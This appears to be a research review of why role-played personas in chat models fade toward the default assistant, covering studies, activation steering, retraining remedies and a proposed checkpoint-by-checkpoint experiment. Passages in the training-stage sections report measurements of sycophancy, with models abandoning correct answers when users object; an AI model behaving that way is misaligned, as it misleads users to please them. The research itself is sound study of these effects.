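In *Persistent Personas?*, seven chat models played eight fictional characters in conversations of 102 rounds, where a round is one message and one reply. The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sizes each of Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama-Nemotron. In some conversations, the user interviewed the character about its life and opinions. In others, the user made requests that real people had sent to chat models, such as one for a shortbread recipe.

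An LLM judge rated each reply on the character's knowledge and style, and on whether it avoided references to being an AI. The ratings had fallen significantly by round 7 of the practical conversations and never recovered, but in the interviews they were significantly lower only in the final rounds. Clinicians' conversations with PatientSim's patients lasted about 20 turns, so a persona that faded as quickly as those in the practical conversations would do so in the first half of the consultation.

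A recipe gives a character few chances to show its personality, which could by itself lower the ratings. So the researchers also asked the models the same questions at ten points, from before the first round to after the last. As the conversations got longer, the models got worse at answering questions about the character's experiences and expertise, about equally after interviews and practical requests. Their answers to a personality questionnaire moved away from the character's traits and towards those of the same model with no persona, and they moved further after practical requests than after interviews.

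The wording changed in the same direction. At the start, Gemini 2.5 Flash's replies as Gaston, the conceited hunter in *Beauty and the Beast*, contained words like "Magnificent", while its replies without a persona contained phrases like "As an AI". Across all the models and characters, software found 41% fewer such distinguishing patterns at the end than at the start. Personas faded less in larger models, but they faded significantly even in the largest.

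### Do unpleasant characters fade faster?

*Persistent Personas?* doesn't test whether negative personas fade faster than others, though its eight characters include Gaston, the paranoid computer HAL 9000 and the manipulative witch Mary Sibley. Its main personality results also average all the traits together, so they don't show agreeableness separately, which would be the most relevant trait here because it includes trust in other people.

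The prompts would complicate such a comparison anyway. Each character's description covers a whole story, and some characters improve over the course of it. The vampire Lestat, for example, goes from selfish to "more compassionate and introspective", so if he mellows over 100 rounds, he may be following his description. The prompt also told every character to respond thoughtfully and elaborate where appropriate, which is the opposite of what a distrustful patient should do.

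*Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that models playing depressed patients tended to act as if they were cured after a few turns of therapy. The paper scored models by the share of their lines that an LLM judge found to fit the persona description.

| Model | Depressed or otherwise distressed patient | Student with a preferred way of learning | Partner in ordinary conversation |
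|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.87 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.96 |

Llama had slightly more trouble with ordinary conversation than with the depressed patient, and the other two models had more trouble with the student, who often gave in when a teacher used a different method. These are small models, and the tasks differ in much more than mood, but the scores don't suggest that negative personas are especially unstable. Depression also differs from distrust, since a depressed patient may still want the therapist's help.

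### Why the persona prompt loses influence

The persona prompt usually appears once, at the start of the conversation, and every message after it competes for the model's attention. When a model writes a token, each of its attention heads (parts of the network that draw on earlier text) spreads a total weight of 1 over all the tokens so far. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024) measured the share that goes to the system message:

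$$\pi(t)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_{t,i}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the system message, and $\alpha_{t,i}$ is the attention weight on token $i$ when there are $t$ tokens so far. If a head weighted all tokens equally, the system message's share of attention would be $n/t$. With a 600-token system message and 60 tokens per exchange, that share would fall from 91% after one exchange to 33% after twenty.

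The measured share of attention on the prompt levelled off while the model wrote a single turn, so the decline doesn't depend only on length, and the other speaker's messages may matter more. The researchers found that this attention fell as the model drifted from its instructions, but they noted that this doesn't show that one caused the other. According to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), the drift was significant within eight rounds when Llama 2 70B, now a very old model, talked to itself.

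The model's own replies could also weaken the persona. Suppose that, given the prompt, the model assigns a 95% probability to the patient being guarded, and that guarded patients answer a question fully 40% of the time, while cooperative patients do so 98% of the time. The probability that the patient is guarded then falls to 89% after one full answer, 56% after three in a row and 18% after five. A few early lapses could therefore turn a distrustful patient into a cooperative one, even if the model kept taking the prompt into account.

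A kind doctor might make a negative persona fade faster. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) suggests that sycophancy may contribute, because training rewards models for socially desirable replies, and the expected reply to kindness is warmth. However, the interviewer in *Persistent Personas?* was friendly throughout, and the characters lasted longer in interviews than in practical conversations, so friendliness doesn't seem to be the main cause of fading in general. It could still matter more for hostile characters, which that study didn't examine separately.

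Researchers also disagree about what a fading persona returns to. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* describes the view that, without a human partner, a model settles into the character that training reinforced most. *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (2026) instead attributes the fading to the "generic priors of the base model". The comparison in *Persistent Personas?* was with fully trained chat models, so it can't show which stage of training is responsible.

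### What internal measurements show

Researchers can partly observe the pull towards the default assistant inside a model. Earlier work found that a direction in a model's activations can control a character trait. Lu and colleagues used the same approach to define an "Assistant Axis", which runs from the model's average activations across many roles to its average as the default assistant. Activations further along this axis mean the model is behaving more like the assistant.

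Pushing activations towards the assistant softened hostile characters. In one example, Llama 3.3 70B played an environmental extremist who proposed vandalism and cyber attacks, but who proposed boycotts and reports to regulators once the researchers pushed the model towards the assistant. Some models refused slightly more often, but usually the model still answered the question in a harmless way. This is good causal evidence that a model can become too nice for its role without refusing or dropping the role.

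The researchers also took the axis from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and pushed the base versions along it. When the base models then completed phrases such as "I would describe myself as", both described kinder, friendlier and more helpful people. Gemma also used words such as "impatient" and "stubborn" less often. The link between being helpful and being agreeable therefore seems to come from pretraining, although post-training makes that character the default.

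The pull toward the assistant persona varies with the topic. Lu and colleagues followed conversations of up to 15 turns in which the model had no assigned persona. The model stayed close to the assistant persona when the user wanted help with code or writing, but moved away when the user discussed emotional problems or asked whether AI was self-aware. The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position after that message, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since its previous reply. The model's position therefore depended more on the latest message than on where it had been before.

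Lu and colleagues found that messages such as narrow tasks, technical questions and requests for practical advice kept the model close to the assistant. This may explain why practical requests made the characters in *Persistent Personas?* fade faster than interviews did. A doctor's questions about medicines, allergies and past operations are also narrow, so they might have a similar effect on a model playing a patient. But Lu and colleagues tested models without a persona, so applying their finding to role-play is a guess.

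To stop a model from drifting away from the assistant, the researchers set a minimum position on the axis. If the activations $h$ fell below the minimum $\tau$ along the axis $v$, the software moved them back:

$$h\leftarrow h-v\cdot\min(\langle h,v\rangle-\tau,\,0).$$

This minimum cut harmful responses to role-play prompts by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four tests of general ability. Replacing it with a maximum could, in principle, stop a difficult character from drifting back to the assistant. But moving away from the assistant doesn't necessarily produce distrust. When Lu and colleagues pushed Llama and Gemma far from it, both began to write mystical, poetic prose. Simulating a distrustful patient would probably require a direction specific to distrust.

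### When a distrustful patient should soften

A good doctor should be able to earn a distrustful patient's trust, so a simulated patient who becomes friendlier hasn't necessarily lost the persona. The persona has faded if the doctor gave the patient no reason to become friendlier. One way to check is to have the same patient meet doctors who behave differently.

Suppose a patient starts with a trust score of 20 out of 100. After ten turns, the score is 55 with a considerate doctor, 40 with a neutral one and 35 with a dismissive one. The patient responds to how the doctor behaves, but gains 15 points even with the dismissive doctor, who gives no reason for trust. If that happens across many conversations, the persona is fading. A patient whose score rises to 45 with the considerate doctor, stays at 20 with the neutral one and falls to 10 with the dismissive one would be much more believable.

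*EIBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well models handle upset users, includes rules of this kind in its simulated user's prompt. The user has separate scores for anger and trust, and one kind sentence should not change either much. A generic acknowledgement is worth a point or two. A reply that changes the user's mind is worth six to eight, but this normally requires several good turns beforehand. Repeating the same approach becomes less effective after the second or third time. When anger is above 60, only concrete help with the user's own situation can lower it.

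Measuring anger and trust separately is useful because a person can calm down without becoming more trusting. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) controlled how its simulated users' emotions developed. Their anger peaked around turns 3 and 4, then gave way to neutral language in turns 5 and 6. The researchers interpret this shift as withdrawal or resignation, but a judge that measured only anger could mistake it for a persona fading or a doctor succeeding.

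Simulated users given only a persona, without this control, stayed emotionally flat throughout. Some negative personas may therefore never develop, in which case comparing early and late turns would show no fading.

### Remedies that leave the model unchanged

If a change to the prompt or the surrounding software brings a persona back, the model must already have been able to play it.

#### Restoring the prompt

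The clearest example of a persona fading involves a friendly one. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, studied Paul, a personal assistant based on Claude Opus 4.5. Paul's software regularly sent it automated messages to check whether anything needed doing. After a series of these checks, the assistant began to refer to Paul as someone else.

The main cause turned out to be a software fault, not the repeated messages. After the first turn, the software stopped including Paul's persona in the system message, although the conversation history was still there. When Fraile Navarro recreated the fault, he found problems in 37 of 40 sessions. He found none in the 20 sessions where the persona was included on every turn. Restoring the missing persona also fixed the problem in all ten sessions where he tried it.

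The conversation could sometimes sustain the persona. In 20 sessions without the prompt where a person had just been talking with Paul, the assistant never treated Paul as someone else. It usually did when a single automated check took the place of that conversation. This fits the idea that a model partly infers its role from the recent conversation.

A lost persona can be hard to notice. Some assistants went back to chatting normally after the user corrected them, but when asked who was speaking, only one of 18 answered as Paul, compared with all 17 assistants that still had the prompt. A simulated patient could also keep the right name and medical history while answering questions as the default assistant would.

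These results show that Claude could still play Paul, but not that repeating a prompt would keep a patient distrustful. In *Persistent Personas?*, the characters faded even though the prompt was there throughout. Abdulhai and colleagues restated the role to their small models at every step and regenerated replies that strayed from it, yet many lines still didn't fit the persona.

#### Separate modules for anger

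*Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (Shim, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4.1 mini to play an ordinary customer and other modules to decide when that customer gets angry. These modules monitor the conversation and trigger anger when the agent says it can't do something, or when it fails to finish the task after the customer has provided all the necessary information.

Each trigger makes an outburst more likely. When an outburst occurs, the software chooses between abuse, a threat and a demand to hurry up, and a model writes the line. The customer then stays cynical for the rest of the conversation. The researchers say their simulator produces more challenging and realistic conversations than simpler prompts do.

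Chat models can evidently write hostile lines when software tells them to, which counts against the idea that harmlessness training has removed that ability. The ordinary simulator may therefore struggle with deciding when to get angry and then staying angry, both of which the modules handle. This is weaker evidence about whether a model can sustain anger without the modules.

The design also keeps the customer unusually cooperative. The customer must provide all the information the agent needs, and the researchers regenerate any conversation in which this doesn't happen. So the customer may insult the agent but can't withhold a booking number or leave early. The customer also stays cynical however well the agent responds, so the agent can't practise winning back their trust.

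#### Detailed behavioural scripts

*Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, whose persona prompts made simulated customers about as polite and brief as real ones, instead added a script to the system message. An automated search started from a program covering four behaviours: brevity, scepticism, frustration and ambiguity. The program described what a user does when each behaviour is present and when it is absent. Google's Gemini 3 Flash turned these descriptions into detailed personas and repeatedly revised the program.

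The search favoured programs whose simulated users resembled real people on 19 measures, such as how often they objected and how early they gave identifying details. It also rewarded variety, so it wouldn't settle on one kind of difficult customer. In a blind test, people judged these simulated users to be human 80.4% of the time, nearly twice as often as they did the standard ones. Agents trained with these users also succeeded more often with real people.

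The simulators were DeepSeek-V3.1, Qwen3-Next-80B and GPT-5.4 mini, and none needed retraining. The script was in the same place as an ordinary persona prompt, so better instructions must have produced the improvement. A label such as "sceptical" may leave the model too much to work out, while a script can specify what to do when the agent makes a mistake.

However, the search measured each conversation as a whole, so a customer who is very sceptical at first and then gives in could have the same average as one who stays mildly sceptical throughout. The results show that a script can make users more realistic overall, but not that it stops them from fading.

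#### Keeping track of trust

*State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios* (Mohta, Sethi and colleagues, 2026) describes a virtual patient whose trust rises when the clinician is considerate, stays the same when the clinician is neutral, and falls when the clinician is dismissive. Each sensitive fact has a trust threshold and a condition for revealing it, and the model playing the patient doesn't receive the fact until both are met.

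A separate algorithm chooses how the patient should behave on each turn. It picks one of seven feelings, one of four attitudes to the clinician, one of eight kinds of reply and one of three levels of intensity, which gives 672 possible combinations. It learns from ratings of earlier replies and can favour keeping the same feeling or attitude from one turn to the next. The system also records which questions the patient refused to answer, so that the patient doesn't answer one later just because it forgot refusing.

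This design lets trust change for a reason and limits accidental disclosure. But Mohta and colleagues describe work in progress and report no results, so their work isn't yet evidence that the design succeeds. Even if it does, it wouldn't show that the model can keep a secret, because the facts are hidden from the model. How the patient refuses to answer, and whether its attitude fits the trust score, would be better evidence of what the model can do.

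### Remedies that retrain the model

A remedy that changes the model itself is harder to interpret. If training on examples of depressed people improves a simulated patient, it may have taught the model how such people talk, or it may have overcome a tendency that kept the model from using what it had already learned.

#### Real conversations about depression

In *Eeyore*, Liu, Brie and colleagues (2025) started with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a chat model that was mediocre at portraying distrust in PatientSim. They trained it on 3,042 conversations between people, including online discussions and counselling sessions. Each conversation came with a profile of the distressed person's symptoms and circumstances, and the model learned to write that person's lines.

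They then used direct preference optimisation, which can also make a model calmer. In the first round, the preferred reply followed the correct profile, and the rejected one followed a profile with 30% of its details changed, such as a severe symptom becoming mild. This produced 1,933 usable pairs. The final round used 250 choices by mental health professionals, who talked with the model and picked the reply that seemed more like a real person with that profile.

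Fifteen counsellors and senior psychology students then compared Eeyore with two systems based on GPT-4o, one of them Patient-Ψ. Eeyore had the highest average on all five criteria, though some differences were not statistically significant. Two of its largest advantages were in avoiding polished, overly detailed answers and in expressing emotion subtly. An LLM interviewer gave all three systems similar scores, which is another reason not to rely only on automatic scoring.

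These results show that preference tuning doesn't inevitably make a character too cheerful or forthcoming. But Liu and colleagues didn't test the training stages separately or include the original Llama model in the comparison, so we can't tell whether the conversations taught the model something new or how much the preference tuning added.

Eeyore's training data also included relatively few people who resisted help, with resistance classified as high in only 249 of the 3,042 conversations (about 8%). A model trained on these data may learn to sound depressed without learning to distrust a counsellor. The experts' overall ratings also don't show whether the character faded during the conversation.

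#### When more human text doesn't help

Krabbe and Shi (2026) found in *Do Personality-Tuned LLMs Make Better Social Agents?* that training on human text can make role-play worse. They used about 582,000 pieces of text labelled by Myers-Briggs type, a popular but disputed way of classifying personality. Most were online forum posts, and about 13% came from a collection of everyday dialogues.

The researchers trained two versions each of Ministral 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, one with a smaller set of added adjustable weights and one with a larger set. Pairs of characters then discussed a work meeting, planned disaster relief or argued about wearing a mask. Three LLM judges tried to identify each speaker's type from the dialogue. The table shows how often their combined judgement was right on two of the four dimensions.

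| Model | Introverted or extroverted | Thinking or feeling |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral, original | 59.6% | 82.0% |
| Ministral, smaller addition | 46.2% | 73.8% |
| Ministral, larger addition | 44.9% | 72.9% |
| Qwen, original | 53.3% | 79.1% |
| Qwen, smaller addition | 45.8% | 77.8% |
| Qwen, larger addition | 42.9% | 75.8% |

After the models were trained, the judges identified introverts and extroverts less accurately than random guessing, which would be right about half the time. The original models also did better on the other two dimensions. But the judges often disagreed with each other, and Myers-Briggs types don't measure distrust or hostility.

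The training data were a poor match for the task. People write differently on a forum than in a work meeting, and one trained model ended a critical conversation with "Love you lots!" The researchers also labelled the dialogues with a classifier, which may have introduced mistakes. The failure therefore doesn't show that the models were incapable of playing these personalities or that helpfulness training was holding them back. Eeyore's better results suggest that training on suitable conversations with matching profiles helps, although the two studies differ too much for a direct comparison.

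#### Rewarding consistency

Abdulhai and colleagues used reinforcement learning to stop simulated patients from being "cured" too quickly. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct played the patient in whole conversations, and an LLM judge rewarded each line that fitted the persona. The training raised the consistency score by 37.6% for patients, 20.6% for students and 58.5% for partners in ordinary conversation. Scores stayed high in longer conversations, and reinforcement learning worked better than training the model to imitate example conversations.

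Reinforcement learning can only reward lines that the model produces, so the original model could probably write suitable lines at least sometimes. The result is therefore somewhat better evidence of existing ability than Eeyore's improvement, which involved new human examples. But the training could also have taught the model new ways to satisfy the judge. For example, a patient who mentions a symptom in every reply might score well without seeming real.

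The reward also treats any departure from the original persona as a mistake. If a therapist gradually helps a patient feel less hopeless, the patient may lose points for improving. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their method may penalise such justified changes. One alternative would be to compare each line with an updated trust or mood score, if clinicians first checked that the score changed at a believable rate.

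## What experiment would tell the explanations apart?

The most informative experiment would test one model on the same roles after each stage of its training, then repeat a stage with one kind of data added or removed. It would need roles for which the explanations predict different results. A distrustful patient isn't enough, because the role is both hostile and secretive, so several explanations predict that a model will play it poorly.

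### What each explanation predicts

In the table below, the rude character is a customer who sneers at a shop assistant but only wants a refund. The courteous swindler is a caller who politely talks a pensioner into moving her savings to a "safe" account.

| Explanation | Anxious patient | Rude customer | Courteous swindler | Forgetful patient | Base model in these roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
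| Harmlessness training | Convincing | Too polite | Gives himself away | Convincing | Convincing |
| Refusal | Convincing | Convincing | Model leaves the role | Convincing | Stays in the role |
| Helpfulness training | Convincing | Rude but too obliging | Convincing | Remembers too much | Convincing |
| Base-model prior | Convincing | Rude at first, then softens | Unclear | Remembers too much | Same faults as the chat model |
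| Faulty prompt or scoring | Convincing | Convincing to people, whatever the score | Convincing to people, whatever the score | Remembers too much only if the prompt contains the fact | Same faults, given the same prompt and judge |

Every explanation predicts that a model can play an anxious patient convincingly, so that role is a control. A model that fails at it is probably bad at role-play in general.

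The rude customer role can distinguish the effects of harmlessness training from those of refusal. A penalty on hostile text would make him too polite, but refusal wouldn't, because a sneer about a late refund contains nothing to refuse. Helpfulness training in its narrow form wouldn't make him more polite, but it would make him volunteer his order number and receipt. If helpfulness training also rewards warmth, it would make him polite too, and this role couldn't distinguish it from harmlessness training. If the base-model prior is responsible, his rudeness should fade as the conversation goes on, since long hostile conversations are probably rare in pretraining text. If people find him rude and the LLM judge doesn't, the problem is in the scoring.

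Harmlessness training and refusal both predict that the model will fail to play the swindler. If harmlessness training softens its output, the model would stay in the role but spoil the fraud, perhaps by suggesting that the pensioner check with her bank, whereas a refusing model would drop the role and object. Helpfulness training predicts little trouble, because the swindler has a smooth answer to everything, much like the cheerful patients who misled the doctor in PatientSim. The prior makes no clear prediction, because its effect depends on how often swindlers speak at length in pretraining text.

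Only helpfulness training, the prior and a faulty prompt predict that a patient meant to be forgetful will remember too much. Hiding the forgotten fact from the model would fix the problem if the prompt were to blame, but if helpfulness training or the prior were to blame, the model would still try to supply an answer.

Comparing the base model with the trained model can distinguish the three training explanations from the prior. It can't distinguish the prior from faulty scoring, because a bad judge would mark down both models, so that distinction requires human judges.

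### Varying hostility, harm and secrecy separately

The swindler has to hide the harm he is doing, so when a model fails to play him, it is hard to tell whether the secrecy or the harm is responsible. A cleaner design would independently vary the character's hostility towards the other speaker, the harmfulness of the content, and the information the character must withhold. Two levels of each would give eight personas.

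Suppose the model plays a man selling a used car. All eight persona sheets contain the same facts: the asking price is £3,800, he would accept £3,000, and the brakes are badly worn.

The experiment varies hostility by having a courteous seller and a hostile one give the buyer the same information. When the buyer asks how many owners the car has had, the courteous seller replies, "Two, and I have the paperwork for both." The hostile one replies, "Two. It's on the paper in your hand, if you can read."

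To vary harm, the experiment has the buyer ask about the brakes. One seller tells her to replace them before driving anywhere. The other politely urges her to take the motorway home even though he admits the brakes are worn, so his advice is dangerous but he is neither hostile nor secretive.

The experiment varies secrecy by having the buyer ask the seller for his lowest price. The open seller says £3,000, and the secretive one says he would rather hear an offer. Keeping that figure private is ordinary bargaining, so harmlessness training is unlikely to discourage it.

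Judges would give tone and disclosure separate signed errors, with negative numbers for too little hostility or too little secrecy. For the four harmless personas, the average tone error is

$$e=b_0+b_HH+b_WW+b_{HW}HW,$$

where $H$ is 1 for a hostile seller, $W$ is 1 for a secretive one, and both are otherwise 0. Suppose the error is −0.1 for the courteous, open seller, −0.9 if he is only hostile, −0.2 if he is only secretive, and −1.8 if he is both. Hostility alone then costs 0.8 points and secrecy alone costs 0.1, which would put the combined seller at −1.0. The other 0.8 points appear only when the model has to do both at once. A result like that would help to explain why a model that can be rude, and can keep a secret, still fails as a distrustful patient.

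### Showing or hiding the forgotten fact

For the forgetful patient, researchers could give one group of simulations a sheet that lists warfarin and says the patient can't remember the name. The other group's sheet would mention only a small evening pill. If the simulated patients named warfarin in 60% of conversations in the first group and guessed it in 10% in the second, having the name on the sheet would account for the difference of 50 percentage points.

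The second group's other answers matter too, since the visible record can't explain an invented drug name. A third sheet could say that the patient's neighbour takes warfarin. If the patient then claimed to take it herself, that would suggest that the word's presence in the prompt is enough to cause the slip.

A base model could seem to play a forgetful persona well only because it loses track of its prompt. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports that the base version of Olmo 2 7B had 194 recall failures per 400 trials, compared with 58 after instruction tuning.

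Researchers should therefore also have each model play the same patient with perfect recall. Suppose the base model names the drug 55% of the time with perfect recall and 45% of the time as the forgetful patient, while the chat model does so 98% and 60% of the time. The chat model names the drug more often as the forgetful patient, but the persona lowers its rate by 38 percentage points and the base model's by only 10.

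### Testing one model after each training stage

The experiment would compare checkpoints (saved copies) of one model from before and after each training stage, since these differ only in the training between them. Models from different companies also differ in pretraining text, size and every later step. If the secretive seller first gives away his price after preference tuning, something in preference tuning caused it. The comparison of two Llama chat models with a shared base was a partial version of this test, but *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) notes that releases such as Llama 3 include no intermediate checkpoints.

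Olmo 3 is the obvious family to use because every stage of its development is public. Ettinger and colleagues name Marin, Apertus and K2-V2 as other fully open families. Tülu 3 8B also has public checkpoints after each post-training stage. It descends from the Llama 3.1 family, so researchers could compare its scores with Llama 3.1 8B's scores in PatientSim.

However, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), instruction tuning for Olmo 3's ordinary chat version started from a checkpoint that had already learned to write out its reasoning, so the test should include that checkpoint as an extra step. Olmo 3 also has versions that went directly from the base model to reinforcement learning. Testing them would show what rewards for correct answers do without the other stages.

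No published study seems to have given distrustful, impatient or forgetful roles to one model after each stage of its training, but several have measured related behaviour in Olmo 3 7B. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (Kumar, Vold and colleagues, 2026) classified the model's replies to 1,652 requests for advice. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) found a direction in the model's activations for each of several traits, shifted the activations along it, and had an LLM judge score the change on a 100-point scale.

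| Measure | Base model | After instruction tuning | After preference tuning | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reassuring advice | 26.9% | 70.2% | 78.2% | 74.0% |
| Harsh, unconstructive advice | 9.7% | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% |
| Abandons a correct answer | not tested | 12% | 32% | about the same |
| Added rudeness when pushed | 38.1 points | 2.5 points | 17.8 points | 20.6 points |
| Added malice when pushed | 16.5 points | 32.3 points | 17.2 points | 19.4 points |

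The polite default seems to begin with instruction tuning, before the model has seen any preference comparisons. Harsh advice nearly disappears at that stage, and so does the effect of pushing the model towards rudeness. Moskvoretskii and colleagues think the polite tone of the example answers is responsible. They credit preference tuning with reducing malice, but it only brought malice back to about the base model's level. Because they derived a new direction for the push at each stage, the 2.5-point effect may reflect a poor direction rather than a model that can hardly be rude. They also prompted the model to express each trait and measured how often its replies succeeded, but single replies can't show how well it would keep up a role in conversation.

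The choice of judge can change which training stage appears responsible. The advice figures in the table are based on GPT-5.4 nano's ratings, in which most of the rise in reassurance came at instruction tuning. With Qwen3.5 27B as the judge, Kumar and colleagues found that reassurance rose from 5.5% to 24.8% after instruction tuning and to 46.4% after preference tuning, so preference tuning added slightly more. With all three of their judges, harsh advice fell by about nine-tenths at instruction tuning. However, the base model received a question-and-answer template and the others a chat prompt, which complicates even that result.

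A persona test should also cover at least two model sizes, because size affects which training stage narrows the range of likely continuations more. In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, instruction tuning narrowed this range by 42.3% and preference tuning by 20.5% in Olmo 2 7B. In the 13B version, the figures were 14.9% and 25.6%, respectively.

A much larger comparison, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026), tested how well models predicted the choices of 208,021 participants in psychology experiments. Base models from the Qwen3, Olmo 3 and Llama 3 families beat their post-trained versions in almost every pair. For Qwen's instruction-tuned models, the loss from post-training grew from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. A test limited to old models could therefore miss a growing problem. But the loss was only 0.04 in Qwen2.5,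 whose chat models played distrust worst in PatientSim, so predicting experimental choices is evidently a poor substitute for testing role-play.

### Changing one kind of preference data

A stage-by-stage test can show when a fault appears, but helpfulness and harmlessness training often happen in the same stage. To separate their effects, researchers could take one instruction-tuned checkpoint and train four copies with direct preference optimisation. One copy would train only on neutral preference pairs, such as better and worse solutions to math problems. The others would train on the same number of pairs, with some replaced by helpfulness pairs, harmlessness pairs, or both.

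If harmlessness training is to blame, the copies trained on harmlessness pairs should play the hostile seller too politely but keep his lowest price secret. If helpfulness training is to blame, the copies trained on helpfulness pairs should reveal that price. Researchers could also split the harmlessness pairs into those that prefer a refusal and those that prefer a gentler answer, to test the effects of refusal and softening separately.

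Blank and colleagues have already run this kind of experiment on Olmo 3 7B, though they measured agreement with the user rather than role-play. In half of the main preference data, Qwen3 32B wrote every preferred answer and the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B wrote every rejected one. Training on that half alone made the model abandon correct answers 35% of the time. When the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers, the rate fell to 0.6%.

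Their results also show why deleting data may not work. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn, and almost none involved a user correcting the model. The larger Qwen model tended to give in to users, and the trained model picked up that habit from answers that looked neutral. Removing up to 60,000 suspicious examples had little effect. A model could also learn politeness from ordinary pairs whose preferred answers came from a polite model, so removing the pairs labelled "safety" might change nothing even if preference tuning were the cause. Adding or reversing pairs would be more informative. Having the same model write both answers in each pair would also help keep out unrelated habits.

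The experiment should also include models trained with no safety data and with very small shares of it. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) varied the safety share of instruction-tuning data from 0% to 60% while keeping the total fixed. Resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) improved sharply at first, with little further gain above 5%. If softening follows the same pattern, comparing 10% with 60% would show almost no difference.

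The amount of training required looks manageable. Soligo and colleagues changed Gemma's expressed frustration with 280 pairs, and Oh and colleagues trained matched copies of one Llama model. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes using the Allen Institute's published scripts to re-run Olmo 2's whole post-training sequence on an altered model and a matched control.

Researchers could test the base-model prior by changing the pretraining text, for example by adding long conversations with guarded people. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that changes to pretraining text affected traits such as narcissism, but that post-training removed most of the effect. Researchers would therefore have to test the model before and after post-training.

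### Controls

Human actors should play the same personas from the same sheets, typing their lines as the model does. If actors also score poorly as forgetful patients, the problem is in the sheet or the scoring. Their performances would also set the target for measuring the signed errors, since they show how much hostility a person puts into the role.

*Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues, 2026) shows how much it can matter who plays the patient. Psychiatrists played patients in 60 scenarios with two AI interviewers, an ordinary chat model and a version trained for the task. Simulated patients then played the same scenarios. The same LLM judge scored the trained interviewer 0.23 higher with simulated patients than with psychiatrists, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the ordinary one 0.10 higher. The trained interviewer's median interview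 also fell from 60 turns to 16. Simulated patients who disclosed too readily would produce this pattern, although the study did not test that directly.

Judges should see the actors' and models' transcripts mixed together, without knowing which model or training stage produced them. Every persona should have the same limits on reply length, because a longer reply gives the judge more evidence of mood. An impatient character may need to answer in three words, so judges should compare his replies with those of an actor playing the same role, not with a talkative character's.

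Researchers should report both the refusal rate and the acting score for each persona. Suppose a model refuses 20 of 100 dialogues and averages 3.5 out of 4 in the rest. If each refusal scores 1, the overall average is 3.0, which looks like slightly weak acting throughout. But leaving refusals out can also mislead, because a model that refuses the hardest roles is then scored only on the easier ones.

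### How many dialogues would it take?

Suppose researchers want to detect a half-point difference between two groups on a scale from 1 to 4. For an 80% chance of detecting it, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference, each group needs about

$$n=\frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\sigma^2}{\delta^2}\approx\frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

dialogues, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores and $\delta$ is the difference. If $\sigma$ is 1, which is fairly cautious for a four-point scale, that means 63 dialogues per group. With a standard deviation of 0.7, 31 would do. PatientSim's 17 conversations per model could reliably detect only a difference of about one point.

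Pairing dialogues from the same persona sheet would reduce the number needed. Schmidgall and colleagues found a paired difference of 0.73 points and a standardised effect of 0.77, which implies that the differences had a standard deviation of about 0.95. With that standard deviation, about 29 pairs would be enough to detect a difference of half a point. But each of their scores was an average of 18 items on a five-point scale, and a single rating would probably vary more.

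Showing that a training stage changed the effect of hostility takes more data, because the researchers have to compare two differences. With $\sigma=1$ and no pairing, detecting a half-point change takes about 250 dialogues per checkpoint, or 32 for each of the eight personas. Four checkpoints would need 1,024 dialogues. At six minutes each, the pace of PatientSim's clinicians, judging them all would take one person about 100 hours.

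These numbers assume that the dialogues are independent. If researchers ran each sheet five times, and scores from the same sheet had a correlation of 0.3, they would need 2.2 times as many dialogues. More dialogues also can't make up for a single unlucky training run, so researchers should train each copy in the preference-data experiment several times with different random seeds.
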